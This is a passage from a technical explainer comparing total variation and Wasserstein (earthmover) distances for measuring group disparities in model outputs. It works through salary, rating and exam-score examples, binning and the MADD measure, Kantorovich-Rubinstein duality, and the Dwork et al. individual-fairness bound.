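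The choice also affects who keeps a disparity when a designer sets a limit instead of demanding exact parity. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, work out the most accurate predictions under each kind of limit, for two groups and squared error. A W1 limit subtracts the same amount from every gap between matching ranks and sets the smaller gaps to zero. A W2 limit shrinks all gaps by the same factor. A limit on the largest gap, which mathematicians call W∞, cuts off whatever exceeds it. Applied to group 1 and the third group, with each limit set at half of the current distance, these rules leave the following gaps in thousands of dollars:

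| Limit | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| W1 halved | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| W2 halved | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Largest gap halved | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Under the W1 limit, the gap closes for people in the middle of the distribution, while people at either end keep two thirds of their original gap. A designer who worries most about the worst-treated people has reason to prefer W2 or a limit on the largest gap.

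The same sensitivity means that a few extreme outputs can make W2 very large. Suppose two groups receive identical salary advice, except that one answer in 10,000 to group 2 is 10 million dollars too high because the model confused two currencies. W1 is then 1,000 dollars and W2 is about 100,000 dollars. Before using W2, an auditor has to decide whether such answers are errors to remove or part of how the system treats the group.

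## When do the two distances disagree, and how do order, units and bins affect them?

Total variation distance is the earthmover distance you get when the ground distance between two outcomes is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. In the career example, a move from nursing to engineering then counts as much as a move from nursing to law, and the average distance of a transport plan is the share of probability it moves. The plan with the smallest average distance moves 20% and leaves the rest in place, so W1 is 0.20, the same as TV. Jacobs (2024), in *Drawing with Distance*, proves this equality for any two distributions over a list of outcomes.

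Panaretos and Zemel note that W1 can use any metric as its ground distance. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical outcomes, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third outcome. An auditor who uses TV has therefore already chosen a ground distance, one that treats all different outcomes as equally far apart.

With any metric, W1 combines how much probability has to move with how far it goes. One of the cheapest plans always leaves in place the probability that the two groups share. In the book-shifting example, sending 60 thousand to 80 and leaving 70 alone cost no more than moving both up by 10. Such a plan moves a share equal to TV, so

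W1 = TV × the average distance travelled by the probability that moves.

In the salary example, three quarters of the probability moves by 5 thousand dollars, and 0.75 × 5 gives the 3.75 thousand found earlier.

No move can be shorter than the smallest gap between two outcomes or longer than the largest gap. This gives the two bounds that Gibbs and Su prove:

smallest gap × TV ≤ W1 ≤ largest gap × TV.

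The salary example has seven different outputs between 55 and 90 thousand dollars. The smallest gap between outputs is 5 thousand dollars and the largest is 35 thousand, so W1 must lie between 3.75 and 26.25 thousand dollars. It equals the lower bound because every move covers the smallest gap.

The bounds limit how much the two distances can disagree. A yes/no output has only one gap between values, so TV and W1 always rank two systems in the same order. On a scale of four equally spaced points, the largest gap is three times the smallest, so W1 can reverse TV's ranking of two systems only if the larger TV is less than three times the smaller.

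Gibbs and Su note that the lower bound disappears when there are infinitely many outcomes, because the gaps between them can then be arbitrarily small. If one group always hears the same salary and the other always hears a salary one cent higher, TV is 1 and W1 is one cent. The upper bound disappears when outputs have no largest value. Gibbs and Su repeat an example from Dudley in which one distribution always gives 0 and the other gives n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, TV shrinks towards zero while W1 stays at 1. Similarly, the currency error described earlier affects one answer in 10,000, so TV is only 0.0001, but W1 is 1,000 dollars.

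### Two models in opposite order

Suppose an auditor compares two salary models and can afford to repair only one of them.

| | Group 1 hears | Group 2 hears | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 thousand | 79 thousand | 1 | 1 thousand |
| Model B | 80 thousand | 80 thousand (90% of answers) or 30 thousand (10%) | 0.1 | 5 thousand |

By TV, Model A is ten times worse. By W1, Model B is five times worse.

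TV measures how often the groups receive different outputs and how easily someone could tell the groups apart. Model A never gives the same salary to both groups, so anyone who sees the figure knows the person's group. Under Model B, the best possible guess is right only 55% of the time when the groups are of equal size. TV matters if a later step can react to small differences. For example, if an employer's software discarded everyone who asked for less than 80 thousand, it would reject all of group 2 under Model A.

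W1 measures how far apart the groups' requests are in dollars. Under Model A, each member of group 2 asks for $1,000 (1.25%) less. Under Model B, one in ten asks for $50,000 less. If people receive what they ask for, Model B is the one to fix.

Reporting TV and W1 together can separate models that one of the distances alone would not. Suppose Model C suggests 80 thousand dollars to group 1 and 75 thousand to group 2. Its TV is 1, the same as Model A's, and its W1 is 5 thousand dollars, the same as Model B's. But Model C spreads the loss over the whole group, while Model B puts all of it on a tenth of the group. Dividing W1 by TV gives the average length of a move, which is 1 thousand dollars for Model A, 50 thousand for Model B and 5 thousand for Model C.

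### Ordered answers

The same problem arises with ordinal outputs. Suppose a model rates job applicants as weak, fair, good or excellent, and two versions of it treat group 2 differently:

| Rating | Group 1 | Group 2, version D | Group 2, version E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Good | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Excellent | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Version D lowers a tenth of the ratings by one step, from excellent to good. Version E lowers a tenth by three steps, from excellent to weak. TV is 0.1 for both. If the ratings are coded 1 to 4, W1 is 0.1 for D and 0.3 for E.

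Computing W1 from the CDFs gives the same result. A four-point scale has three boundaries between neighbouring ratings. At each boundary, the gap between the CDFs is the difference in the share of answers below it, and W1 is the sum of the three gaps. The gaps are 0, 0 and 0.1 for version D, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for version E.

The codes 1 to 4 assume that all steps are the same size. This is the assumption that Stevens warned about for averages of ordinal scores, and W1 on coded answers relies on it too. If the steps have sizes s1, s2 and s3 instead, and the gaps at the boundaries are g1, g2 and g3, then

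W1 = s1 × g1 + s2 × g2 + s3 × g3.

The sizes assigned to the steps between ratings can change which model has the larger W1. Suppose one model lowers 15% of group 2's ratings from excellent to good, and another lowers 10% from good to fair. With equal steps of 1, W1 is 0.15 for the first model and 0.10 for the second. But an employer who interviews only good and excellent applicants has reason to treat the step from fair to good as larger. If that step has size 3 and the others stay at 1, W1 is still 0.15 for the first model but rises to 0.30 for the second.

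An auditor can check whether the step sizes affect the ranking before arguing about what they should be. If one model's gap is at least as large as the other's at every boundary, its W1 is at least as large for any step sizes. Versions D and E meet this condition. The two models in the last example don't, because each has a gap at a boundary where the other has none, so their ranking depends on the step sizes.

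Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use both distances to compare language models' answers with those of survey respondents. They use TV for nominal answers. For ordered answers they use W1 divided by the distance between the first and last answer, so that both scores run from 0 to 1. They average the scores over 193 questions, 18 of which are nominal.

The scores share a range but are not equivalent. If a tenth of the answers move by one step, the score is 0.033 on a four-point question and 0.011 on a ten-point question. If a tenth of the answers to a nominal question change, the score is 0.1. The average therefore gives more weight to small shifts on nominal questions and short scales. With so few nominal questions, mixing the distances probably has little effect on the averages, but differences in scale length could have more.

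### Choosing the distance between categories

An auditor can also decide how far apart categories are. Jacobs mentions that Rubner and colleagues compared images by their colours, and took the ground distance between two colours from experiments on how different they look to people. Careers have no agreed scale of this kind, so the choice depends on what the auditor wants to measure.

If pay is what matters, the ground distance can be the difference in salary. With the earlier salaries of $80,000 for nursing, $100,000 for engineering, $60,000 for teaching and $120,000 for law, an optimal plan moves 0.15 from nursing to engineering and 0.05 from teaching to law. W1 is then 0.15 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $60,000 = $6,000.

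An auditor who cares about the kind of education might put two careers 0.5 apart when both need a science degree or neither does, and 1 apart otherwise. Every move in the same plan then covers a distance of 0.5, so W1 is 0.10, half of the TV. If the auditor instead considers nursing close to teaching and engineering close to law, every move is between the two pairs and covers a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.20, equal to the TV.

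Merging categories is an extreme version of the same choice, because it sets the distance between them to zero. Earlier, sorting the careers by whether they need a science degree made TV zero. Setting a distance of 0.5 between the careers in each pair keeps some of the information that merging discards.

Gibbs and Su's bounds limit the effect of such choices. If no two careers are closer than 0.5 or further apart than 1, W1 for the career example must lie between 0.10 and 0.20. A reader who disagrees with the auditor's distances can therefore see how much those distances could have affected the result. Publishing the distances before measuring still makes sense, because an auditor who sees the data first can choose distances that make a gap look small.

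Custom distances also help when an ordered scale includes an answer with no place in the order. If the rating model may also answer "cannot say", the auditor can put that answer at the same distance from each of the four ratings. This distance must be at least 1.5 steps. Otherwise going from weak to excellent through "cannot say" would be shorter than the direct distance of 3 steps, and the ground distance would no longer be a metric.

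A metric must also be symmetric, and some natural measures aren't. For example, retraining a teacher as an engineer may take more years than retraining an engineer as a teacher. The plan that minimizes the total years of retraining is still meaningful, but the total depends on which group comes first.

### Units, logarithms and ranges

TV depends only on whether two outputs are the same, so changing dollars to euros or salaries to their logarithms leaves it at 0.75 in the salary example. W1 has the units of the output, so the same distance is 3.75 in thousands of dollars and 3,750 in dollars. A W1 of "3.75" means very little without its unit.

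Taking logarithms makes W1 compare ratios instead of differences. In the salary example, the natural logarithms of the two groups' salaries differ by about 0.087, 0.074, 0 and 0.057 at matching ranks. These average about 0.055, which corresponds to a typical gap of 5% to 6%.

Taking logarithms can also reverse the ranking of two gaps. Suppose a model suggests paying male cleaners 30 thousand dollars and female cleaners 20 thousand, and male lawyers 220 thousand and female lawyers 200 thousand. In dollars, the gap for lawyers is twice the gap for cleaners. In natural logarithms, the gap is 0.41 for cleaners and 0.10 for lawyers. An auditor who cares about total pay should use dollars, while one who cares about each person's pay relative to their income has reason to use logarithms.

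Becker and colleagues see W1's sensitivity to scale as a weakness for scores that predict risk. Logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes/no outcomes, computes a linear score that can take any value and converts it to a probability. Either can be used as the risk score, and both put people in the same order, but they give different values of W1. Suppose one lender's model gives the two groups repayment probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and another lender's model gives 0.98 and 0.99. On the probability scale the gaps are 0.10 and 0.01, so the first model looks worse. On the linear scale they are 0.41 and 0.70, so the second model looks worse.

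Becker and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by choosing a transformation that stretches the parts of the scale where the groups are similar and shrinks the parts where they differ. This would lower the measured disparity without changing anyone's rank. They therefore also propose a rank-based version of W1, which such transformations don't affect.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to keep the original scale. It criticises measures that count only how many people in each group fall on one side of a threshold, because these ignore the score values, and adds that lenders often base their strategies on the whole score or its distribution instead of a single cut-off.

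The two positions fit different uses of a number. If a score is used only to rank applicants, as when a bank approves the top thousand, rescaling it without changing the order affects no one, so a disparity measure should not change either. If the number is the treatment itself, such as a salary or an interest rate, squeezing the scale changes what people receive, and a measure that stayed the same would be wrong.

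Dividing W1 by the range of the outputs removes the units, and by the upper bound the result is at most TV. In the salary example, the outputs run from 55 to 90 thousand dollars, so the result is 3.75/35, or about 0.11. If the same audit also covers other jobs, with suggestions from 30 to 400 thousand, and the auditor divides by that wider range, the result for the same advice drops to about 0.01.

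The worst option is to divide each system's W1 by its own range. Model A's W1 and range are both 1 thousand dollars, so its score is 1/1 = 1. Model B's W1 is 5 thousand and its range is 50 thousand, so its score is 5/50 = 0.1. Dividing by separate ranges turns W1 into TV here and reverses the ranking. With a common range of 50 thousand, the scores are 0.02 and 0.10, in the original order. The auditor therefore needs to fix one range in advance for all the systems being compared.

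Probabilities have a natural range from 0 to 1, but a large relative difference can still look negligible on that scale when nearly all scores are close together. If a fraud detector gives everyone in one group a risk of 0.01 and everyone in another a risk of 0.03, W1 is only 0.02, although the second group's predicted risk is three times as high.

### Bins

TV doesn't depend on units, but on numerical outputs it depends on which values the auditor treats as the same. Auditors usually sort the values into bins and compare the share of each group that falls in each bin. The table shows how binning affects TV in the salary example, with salaries in thousands of dollars.

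| Treatment of the salaries | TV |
|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.75 |
| Bins of 10, starting at 50 | 0.50 |
| Bins of 20, starting at 50 | 0.25 |
| Bins of 10, starting at 55 | 0 |

The last row has the same bin width as the second, but its edges put 55 with 60, 65 with 70, and 85 with 90. Merging narrow bins into wider ones never raises TV, because merging categories is a form of processing. Moving the edges can raise or lower it.

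W1 is more stable. Replacing each salary with the middle of its bin moves it by at most half the bin's width. This happens in both groups, so W1 can change by at most one full width, which here is 10 thousand dollars. With bins starting at 50, W1 rises to 7.5 thousand, and with bins starting at 55 it falls to zero. These errors are large, but the auditor can make them as small as needed by using narrower bins, or avoid them by computing W1 without bins.

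Narrow bins do not solve the problem for TV. Suppose an auditor splits one group at random into two halves and compares their scores, which the model reports to ten decimal places. Almost no two people have exactly the same score, so TV between the halves is close to 1, even though both come from the same group. Gibbs and Su give a mathematical example. The number of heads in n coin tosses, suitably rescaled, follows the normal curve more closely as n grows, but TV between the two is 1 for every n, because the count takes only finitely many values and the normal curve gives each single value a probability of zero.

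Very narrow bins therefore push TV towards 1, and a single bin for all values makes it 0. A sensible bin width is the smallest difference that would matter to the people concerned, but TV still depends on where the bins start. If bins 10 thousand wide start at 70 thousand, Model A's salaries of 79 and 80 thousand are in different bins and TV is 1, but if the bins start at 75 thousand, both salaries are in the same bin and TV is 0.

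An auditor can avoid bin edges by counting a move as 0 if it is at most 5 thousand dollars and as 1 if it is longer. The transport plan with the lowest total then gives the share of probability that has to move by more than 5 thousand dollars. This share is 0 for the salary example and for Model A, and 0.1 for Model B. The related Prokhorov metric, which Gibbs and Su include in their survey, is the smallest ε for which some plan moves at most a share ε of the probability by more than a distance ε.

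The simple tolerance is easier to explain, but it is not a metric, because it treats 70 thousand as equal to 75 and 75 as equal to 80, but 70 as different from 80. One group could therefore be "equal" to a second, and the second to a third, while the first and third are completely different, so an auditor with several groups has to compare every pair.

### Model Absolute Density Distance

Education researchers have built a measure on binned scores. Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, introduced the Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD) for models that predict whether a student will pass a course. The model gives each student a probability of passing. An analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, calculates the share of each group in each bin, and adds up the absolute differences:

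MADD = the sum, over all bins, of |group 1's share − group 2's share|.

MADD ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the TV distance between the binned predictions. It does not use the students' real results. In *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, Verger, Fan and colleagues explain that these results are not always a reliable standard for fairness because hidden historical biases may have affected them.

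In the 2023 paper, the researchers set the bin width to 0.01 by judgement. The later study replaces this with a search. It starts from a theorem about how closely the binned distance approaches the true distance between the groups' smooth underlying distributions. With n1 and n2 students in the two groups, the error is smallest when the width is of the order of

(1/√n1 + 1/√n2)^(2/3).

For 10,000 students in each group, this is about 0.074. Larger groups allow narrower bins, but a small group forces wider ones even if the other is large. For groups of 1,000 and 100 students, the formula gives 0.26, which would leave only three bins. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the formula gives only a rough scale for the width.

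Verger, Fan and colleagues therefore look for widths at which MADD barely changes. Their algorithm calculates MADD for many widths, a thousand in their simulation. It then examines every stretch of neighbouring widths that contains at least 50 values of MADD and is at least 0.45 times as wide as the result of the formula. It returns the average MADD over the stretch where MADD has the smallest standard deviation. The researchers say the 50 and the 0.45 are arbitrary and users can change them.

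They tested the method on simulated scores, 10,000 per group, from two distributions with a known distance. The algorithm chose bin widths from 0.007 to 0.040 and returned a MADD of 1.19 (a TV of about 0.6), which matched the true distance. The error grew quickly at widths above about 0.1, so they advise against using fewer than ten bins. The test shows that the search can find the right answer for two large groups with smooth and very different distributions. It is weaker evidence that the search works for small groups that are nearly alike, where narrow bins produce a gap by chance.

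On real data, the search made little difference. The researchers recalculated MADD for four models that predict results in a social science course at the Open University in the United Kingdom, comparing students by gender, poverty and disability. Seven of the twelve values stayed the same, and the other five changed by 0.026 on average. The largest change was from 0.52 to 0.47. Bin width hardly matters for two of the models, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, because they give only a few distinct probabilities.

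*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) describes MADD as a measure of how severe discrimination is, but MADD measures severity only in the sense that TV does. Suppose group 1's predictions all fall between 0.50 and 0.51 and group 2's all fall between 0.51 and 0.52. With bins of 0.01, MADD is 2, its maximum. It would also be 2 if one group's predictions were near 0.1 and the other's were near 0.9, a difference that could decide who gets a scholarship. W1 is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

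The Open University results lack the same information. For the logistic regression model, MADD between students from more and less deprived areas was 1.85, so the two groups' binned predictions overlapped by only 7.5%. MADD doesn't measure how far apart the predictions were, so the groups' predicted chances of passing could typically have differed by five percentage points or by fifty. The 2025 study of educational datasets avoids this problem by reporting W1 beside MADD. It uses smooth curves instead of bins, but the analyst still has to choose a width for the smoothing.

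*Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes a similar pair of measures for predicted probabilities. One is the area between the two groups' density curves, which MADD estimates. The other is the area between their CDFs, which is W1. The paper uses the term "total variation" for both, and its version of the density measure leaves out the factor of one half. In fairness studies of numerical scores, "TV" can therefore refer to either area, so readers should check which one a study uses before comparing its value with another study's.

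## How are Lipschitz functions connected to earthmover distance?

A suggested salary or a predicted chance of passing a course matters because of its consequences. If each output leads to a payoff between 0 and B, two groups' average payoffs differ by at most B × TV. Earthmover distance gives a similar guarantee for payoffs that change gradually with the output. Lipschitz functions are the precise version of this idea of gradual change.

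A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for any two outputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

where d is the ground distance. Suppose an employer pays a bonus equal to a tenth of salary. Two employees whose salaries differ by 10 thousand dollars then receive bonuses that differ by 1 thousand, and the same ratio holds for any two salaries, so the bonus is 0.1-Lipschitz. It remains 0.1-Lipschitz if the employer caps it at 8 thousand dollars, because the cap only makes it stop rising. An income tax with a top rate of 40% is 0.4-Lipschitz, since an extra dollar of salary never adds more than 40 cents of tax. Dwork and colleagues place a similar condition on how a system treats people, but here f starts from the system's output.

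### The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem

The theorem that Kantorovich and Rubinshtein proved in the 1950s gives a second way to calculate earthmover distance:

The earthmover distance W1(P, Q) between two groups' output distributions, P and Q, is the largest amount by which the average of f for group 1 can exceed the average of f for group 2, where f is any 1-Lipschitz function.

The minimum transport cost, W1, therefore equals the largest gap between the groups' averages for any 1-Lipschitz function. Dividing an L-Lipschitz function by L makes it 1-Lipschitz, so the gap in averages for an L-Lipschitz function is at most L × W1. In the salary example, W1 is $3,750 and the bonus is a 0.1-Lipschitz function of salary, so the groups' average bonuses can differ by at most $375.

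The easy half of the proof shows in three steps that no 1-Lipschitz function can produce a gap larger than W1.

1. Take any transport plan π. Its rows add up to group 1's probabilities and its columns to group 2's, so the gap between the two averages of f is the sum, over all x and y, of π(x, y) × (f(x) − f(y)).
2. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, f(x) − f(y) is at most d(x, y) for every pair.
3. The gap is therefore at most the sum of π(x, y) × d(x, y), which is the plan's average distance. This is true of every plan, including the cheapest, whose average distance is W1.

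In the salary example, the plan that spreads probability evenly over all sixteen cells gives an upper bound of $13,750 on the gap, while the sorted plan lowers that bound to $3,750.

Any 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on W1. If this bound equals the average distance of some plan, it equals W1. The lower bound from the two means is the case f(x) = x.

### Reading the function as prices

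It is harder to show that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches W1. The usual proof treats the function as a list of prices. Willerton (2021), in *Optimal Transport and Enriched Categories II*, describes bakeries that have to supply loaves to cafés. The owner can carry the bread, at a cost that depends on the distance, and would choose the cheapest plan. A contractor offers instead to buy the bread at every bakery and sell it back at every café. The owner is not overcharged if, for each pair of bakery and café, the selling price exceeds the buying price by no more than the cost of carrying a loaf between them.

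The same three steps as above show that, under that limit, the contractor can't earn more than the cheapest plan costs. By strong duality, a general theorem about linear programs, the contractor can earn exactly that much with some list of prices. Every linear program has a dual, with one unknown for each condition in the original and one condition for each unknown in the original. In the salary example, the original has 16 possible moves and 8 conditions, one for each row and column total, so the dual has 8 prices and 16 limits on them. Willerton notes that strong duality is much harder to prove than the upper bound on the contractor's earnings.

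David Kewei Lin sketches how to get the prices from the cheapest plan. He first removes loops. If two bakeries each supply the same two cafés, the first bakery can send more to one café and the second bakery more to the other without changing any total. Neither this shift nor its opposite can lower the cost, because the plan is already the cheapest, so both leave it unchanged. The shift can therefore continue until one of the four moves disappears. Longer loops disappear in the same way. Lin then fixes the price at one place. Each remaining move determines the price at its other end, because the two prices must differ by exactly the cost of the move. The prices must also respect the limit for pairs that the plan doesn't use, which is possible because otherwise there would be a cheaper plan.

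So far the contractor has used separate lists of buying and selling prices, but one list is enough when the cost of carrying is a distance. Given the buying prices, the highest selling price the contractor can set at a place x is the minimum, over all places y, of the buying price at y plus the distance from y to x. Call this f(x). Moving x changes each of these sums by at most the distance moved, so f is 1-Lipschitz. Also, f(x) is never above the buying price at x, because y can be x itself. The contractor can therefore use f as the buying price too, and earn at least as much. *Functional Analysis* (2021) uses this argument in a short proof that also covers distributions with infinitely many outputs.

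In the salary example, group 2's salaries are the bakeries, group 1's are the cafés, and the price at each point is the salary itself. The contractor buys at 55, 65, 80 and 85 and sells at 60, 70, 80 and 90, earning 5, 5, 0 and 5, or 3.75 on average.

### Which function reaches the maximum?

When outputs lie on a line, we can construct a 1-Lipschitz function f that makes the gap between two groups' averages as large as possible. Divide the line into short stretches. A group's average of f is the value of f at the bottom of the line plus, for each stretch, the amount f rises there times the share of the group above it. The gap between the groups' averages is therefore the sum, over all stretches, of the rise times the difference between the groups' shares above that stretch. A 1-Lipschitz function can rise or fall by at most the length of the stretch, so the gap is largest when f has slope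 1 wherever group 1 has the larger share above and slope −1 wherever group 2 does. This largest gap is the area between the two CDFs, which is W1.

In the salary example, group 1's share above any point is never smaller than group 2's, so the identity function, f(x) = x, which rises at full slope everywhere, reaches the maximum. Its gap is the difference in mean salary, 3.75 thousand dollars. The bonus is a tenth of the salary, so the gap in average bonuses is 375 dollars, the most the theorem allows.

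Other functions besides the identity also reach the maximum. The groups' shares differ only between 55 and 60, 65 and 70, and 85 and 90 thousand dollars, so a function that rises at full slope there and stays flat elsewhere also gives a gap of 3.75 thousand. Panaretos and Zemel point out that we can learn a lot about the solution to one problem, the plan or the prices, from the solution to the other. Here the best plan moves probability across the same three stretches.

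The two groups' means can also be equal while W1 is large. Suppose both groups' test scores are normally distributed with mean 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in group 1 and 14 in group 2. The identity function gives a gap of zero. Group 1 has the larger share above any given score below 50, because more of group 2 scores lower than that, while group 2 has the larger share above any given score over 50. The best function is therefore |x − 50|, which decreases up to 50 and increases after it.

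The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is about 0.798 times its standard deviation. That is about 4.8 points for group 1 and 11.2 points for group 2, a gap of about 6.4 points. The rank formula gives the same result. The score at each rank is 50 plus the standard deviation times a number z that depends only on the rank, so the groups' scores at that rank differ by 8 × |z|, which averages 8 × 0.798, or about 6.4. W1 is therefore about 6.4 points, and |x − 50| reaches the maximum over 1-Lipschitz functions.

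A gap of this kind can have practical effects even though the means are equal. If a school pays a prize of one dollar for each point above 50, members of group 2 receive about $3.20 more on average. If it also charges one dollar for each point below 50, the average gap is zero. An auditor who looked only at average scores would correctly predict no gap when the school does both, but would miss the gap when it only pays prizes.

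When outputs have several parts, the best function can also show which combination of parts differs. In the earlier example, group A is told either 70 thousand dollars with no remote days or 80 thousand with three, while group B is told 70 thousand with three or 80 thousand with none. The separate distributions of salary and remote days match, so any function that adds a value for the salary to a value for the remote days has the same average in both groups. But if a function is 6 thousand for group A's two offers and 0 for group B's, its averages differ by 6 thousand, which equals W1 when each remote day counts as 2 thousand dollars. This function is 1-Lipschitz because each of group A's offers is at least 6 thousand away from each of group B's.

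For outputs with many dimensions, such as images, *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) proposed estimating W1 by training a neural network with limited slope to make the gap between its average outputs for the two groups as large as possible. Even when its slope stays within the limit, the network may miss the best function, so its estimate is only a lower bound on W1 (*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, 2018). *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) found that the common method of merely penalizing the network for having the wrong slope does not give a meaningful approximation of W1.

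### Gradual and abrupt consequences

By the earlier payoff guarantee, TV is the largest gap in averages that any function with values between 0 and 1 can produce, however abruptly the function changes. The function that reaches it is 1 for every output that group 1 receives more often and 0 for the rest. Galichon and Henry (2026) note in *An Econometrician's Guide to Optimal Transport* that, by duality, TV equals W1 when any two different outputs are 1 apart. A function is then 1-Lipschitz when its values differ by at most 1, and adding a constant puts them all between 0 and 1 without changing the gap in averages.

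For the two normal distributions, the best function for TV jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of about 41.4 and back to 0 at about 58.6. About 85% of group 1 and 46% of group 2 score between those values, so TV is about 0.39. The best function for W1 has no jumps and a constant slope on each side of 50.

W1 limits the gap for any consequence that is a Lipschitz function of the output, even an unbounded one, while TV limits the gap for any bounded consequence, even one that jumps. The table compares these guarantees with the actual gaps in the salary example, in dollars. The TV guarantee is 0.75 times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs for salaries from $55,000 to $90,000.

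| Consequence of the salary | Actual gap in averages | Limit from W1 | Limit from TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of a tenth of salary | 375 | 375 | 2,625 |
| The same bonus, capped at 8,000 | 250 | 375 | 1,875 |
| Tax of 20% up to 70,000 and 40% above | 1,000 | 1,500 | 8,250 |
| Payment of 1,000 for salaries of at least 70,000 | 250 | None | 750 |

W1 gives the tighter limit for the first three because the salaries differ often but not by much. TV can give the tighter limit when differences are rare and large. Model B, which suggested 30 thousand dollars instead of 80 thousand to a tenth of group 2, had a TV of 0.1 and a W1 of 5 thousand dollars. Suppose an employer pays 50 cents for each dollar of salary above 78 thousand, up to a maximum of 1,000 dollars. This payment is 0.5-Lipschitz, so W1 limits the gap in average payment to 2,500 dollars. TV limits it to 100 dollars, which is the actual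 gap. When a consequence is both bounded and gradual, both limits hold and the auditor can use the smaller one.

W1 gives no limit for the last row of the table because the payment is a step function, which is not Lipschitz. The payment rises by 1,000 dollars between salaries of 69,999 and 70,000 dollars, so L would have to be at least 1,000. It rises by the same amount between 69,999.99 and 70,000 dollars, so L would have to be at least 100,000. The required L grows without bound as the salaries get closer, so no finite L works.

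W1 alone therefore gives no bound on the gap at a single cut-off. If one group always hears 70,000 dollars and the other always hears one cent less, W1 is one cent, but everyone in the first group receives the payment and nobody in the second does. If the employer phased the payment in evenly between 65,000 and 70,000 dollars, the payment would be a 0.2-Lipschitz function of the amount heard, and the groups' average payments would differ by a fifth of a cent.

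The problem goes away when there is a minimum distance between different outputs. On a rating scale coded 1 to 4, a rule that invites everyone rated good or excellent goes from 0 to 1 over one step, so it is 1-Lipschitz on that scale. The gap between two groups' invitation rates is then at most W1, measured in steps.

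## If similar people are treated similarly, how different can two groups' outcomes be?

Earthmover distance limits the gap in average bonuses because a bonus changes gradually with salary. The same mathematics applies one step earlier, with people in place of salaries and the decision rule in place of the bonus. Dwork and colleagues built their 2011 theory of fairness on this idea. They hold that a rule should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand, whatever groups they belong to. Researchers call this individual fairness, whereas group fairness, such as statistical parity, compares whole groups.

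### The similarity condition

The theory starts from a similarity metric d(x, y), a stated distance between any two people that says how alike they are for the task. For a loan, the metric might depend only on ability to repay. The rule gives each person x a distribution μ_x over outcomes, and it must satisfy

TV(μ_x, μ_y) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. Applicants at distance 0 must have identical chances. At a distance of 1 or more, the condition allows any difference, because TV never exceeds 1.

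Within these limits, a company can pursue its own aims by stating how much it loses from each outcome for each person. A linear program then finds the rule with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy the condition. At least one such rule always exists, because giving everybody the same probabilities satisfies the condition under any metric. In Dwork and colleagues' credit-card example, the advertising network that holds the personal data assigns people to categories and the card company supplies only its losses, so nobody has to trust the card company to be fair.

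In the salary example, both distances compared outputs. Here, TV compares the outcomes that two people may receive, while earthmover distance compares the two groups of people, with the similarity metric as its ground distance. W1 depends only on who is in each group and on the metric, so an auditor can calculate it before any rule exists.

### The largest possible gap

Dwork and colleagues ask how far a rule that satisfies the condition can still depart from statistical parity. They define the bias between groups S and T as the largest possible value of

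(S's average probability of acceptance) − (T's average probability of acceptance),

over all yes/no rules that satisfy the similarity condition. Considering only yes/no rules loses nothing. For a rule with many outcomes, count as "accepted" anyone who receives an outcome that S receives more often than T. The gap in acceptance then equals the TV between the groups' outcomes, and the simplified rule still satisfies the condition, because processing outputs cannot increase TV.

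Their Theorem 3.3 states that

bias(S, T) ≤ W1(S, T),

and that the two are equal if no two people are more than 1 apart.

For a yes/no outcome, TV between two people's outcomes is the difference in their acceptance probabilities, so the similarity condition makes the acceptance probability a 1-Lipschitz function of the person. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the two groups' average acceptance probabilities therefore differ by at most W1.

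To prove equality, we need a rule that reaches the bound. By the same theorem, some 1-Lipschitz function on people has group averages that differ by exactly W1, but its values may not be probabilities. Adding a constant makes its lowest value 0 without changing the difference. If no two people are more than 1 apart, its highest value is then at most 1, so its values are valid acceptance probabilities. Only this step of the proof uses the restriction on distances.

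If distances can exceed 1, W1 can exceed the bias. Suppose a fifth of S is at distance 3 from everyone else, while the rest of S and all of T are at one position. W1 is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A gap that large would require the distant fifth's acceptance probability to be 3 higher than everyone else's, but probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the largest possible gap is 0.2, when only the distant fifth is accepted. An auditor can avoid the problem by replacing every distance above 1 with 1. The same rules still satisfy the condition, because TV never exceeds 1, and the bias then always equals W1.

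As an example of the bound, suppose three types of people are at positions 0, 0.1 and 0.4 on a line, and the similarity metric is the distance between positions.

| Position | Share of S | Share of T | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Moving the half of S at position 0 to position 0.4 turns S into T, so W1 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The acceptance probabilities satisfy the similarity condition because they differ by exactly the distance between positions. S's acceptance rate is 35% and T's is 15%, so the gap is 0.20, which equals W1 and is the largest gap the condition allows. Without the condition, a rule could accept everyone at position 0 and nobody at 0.4, and the gap would be 0.50.

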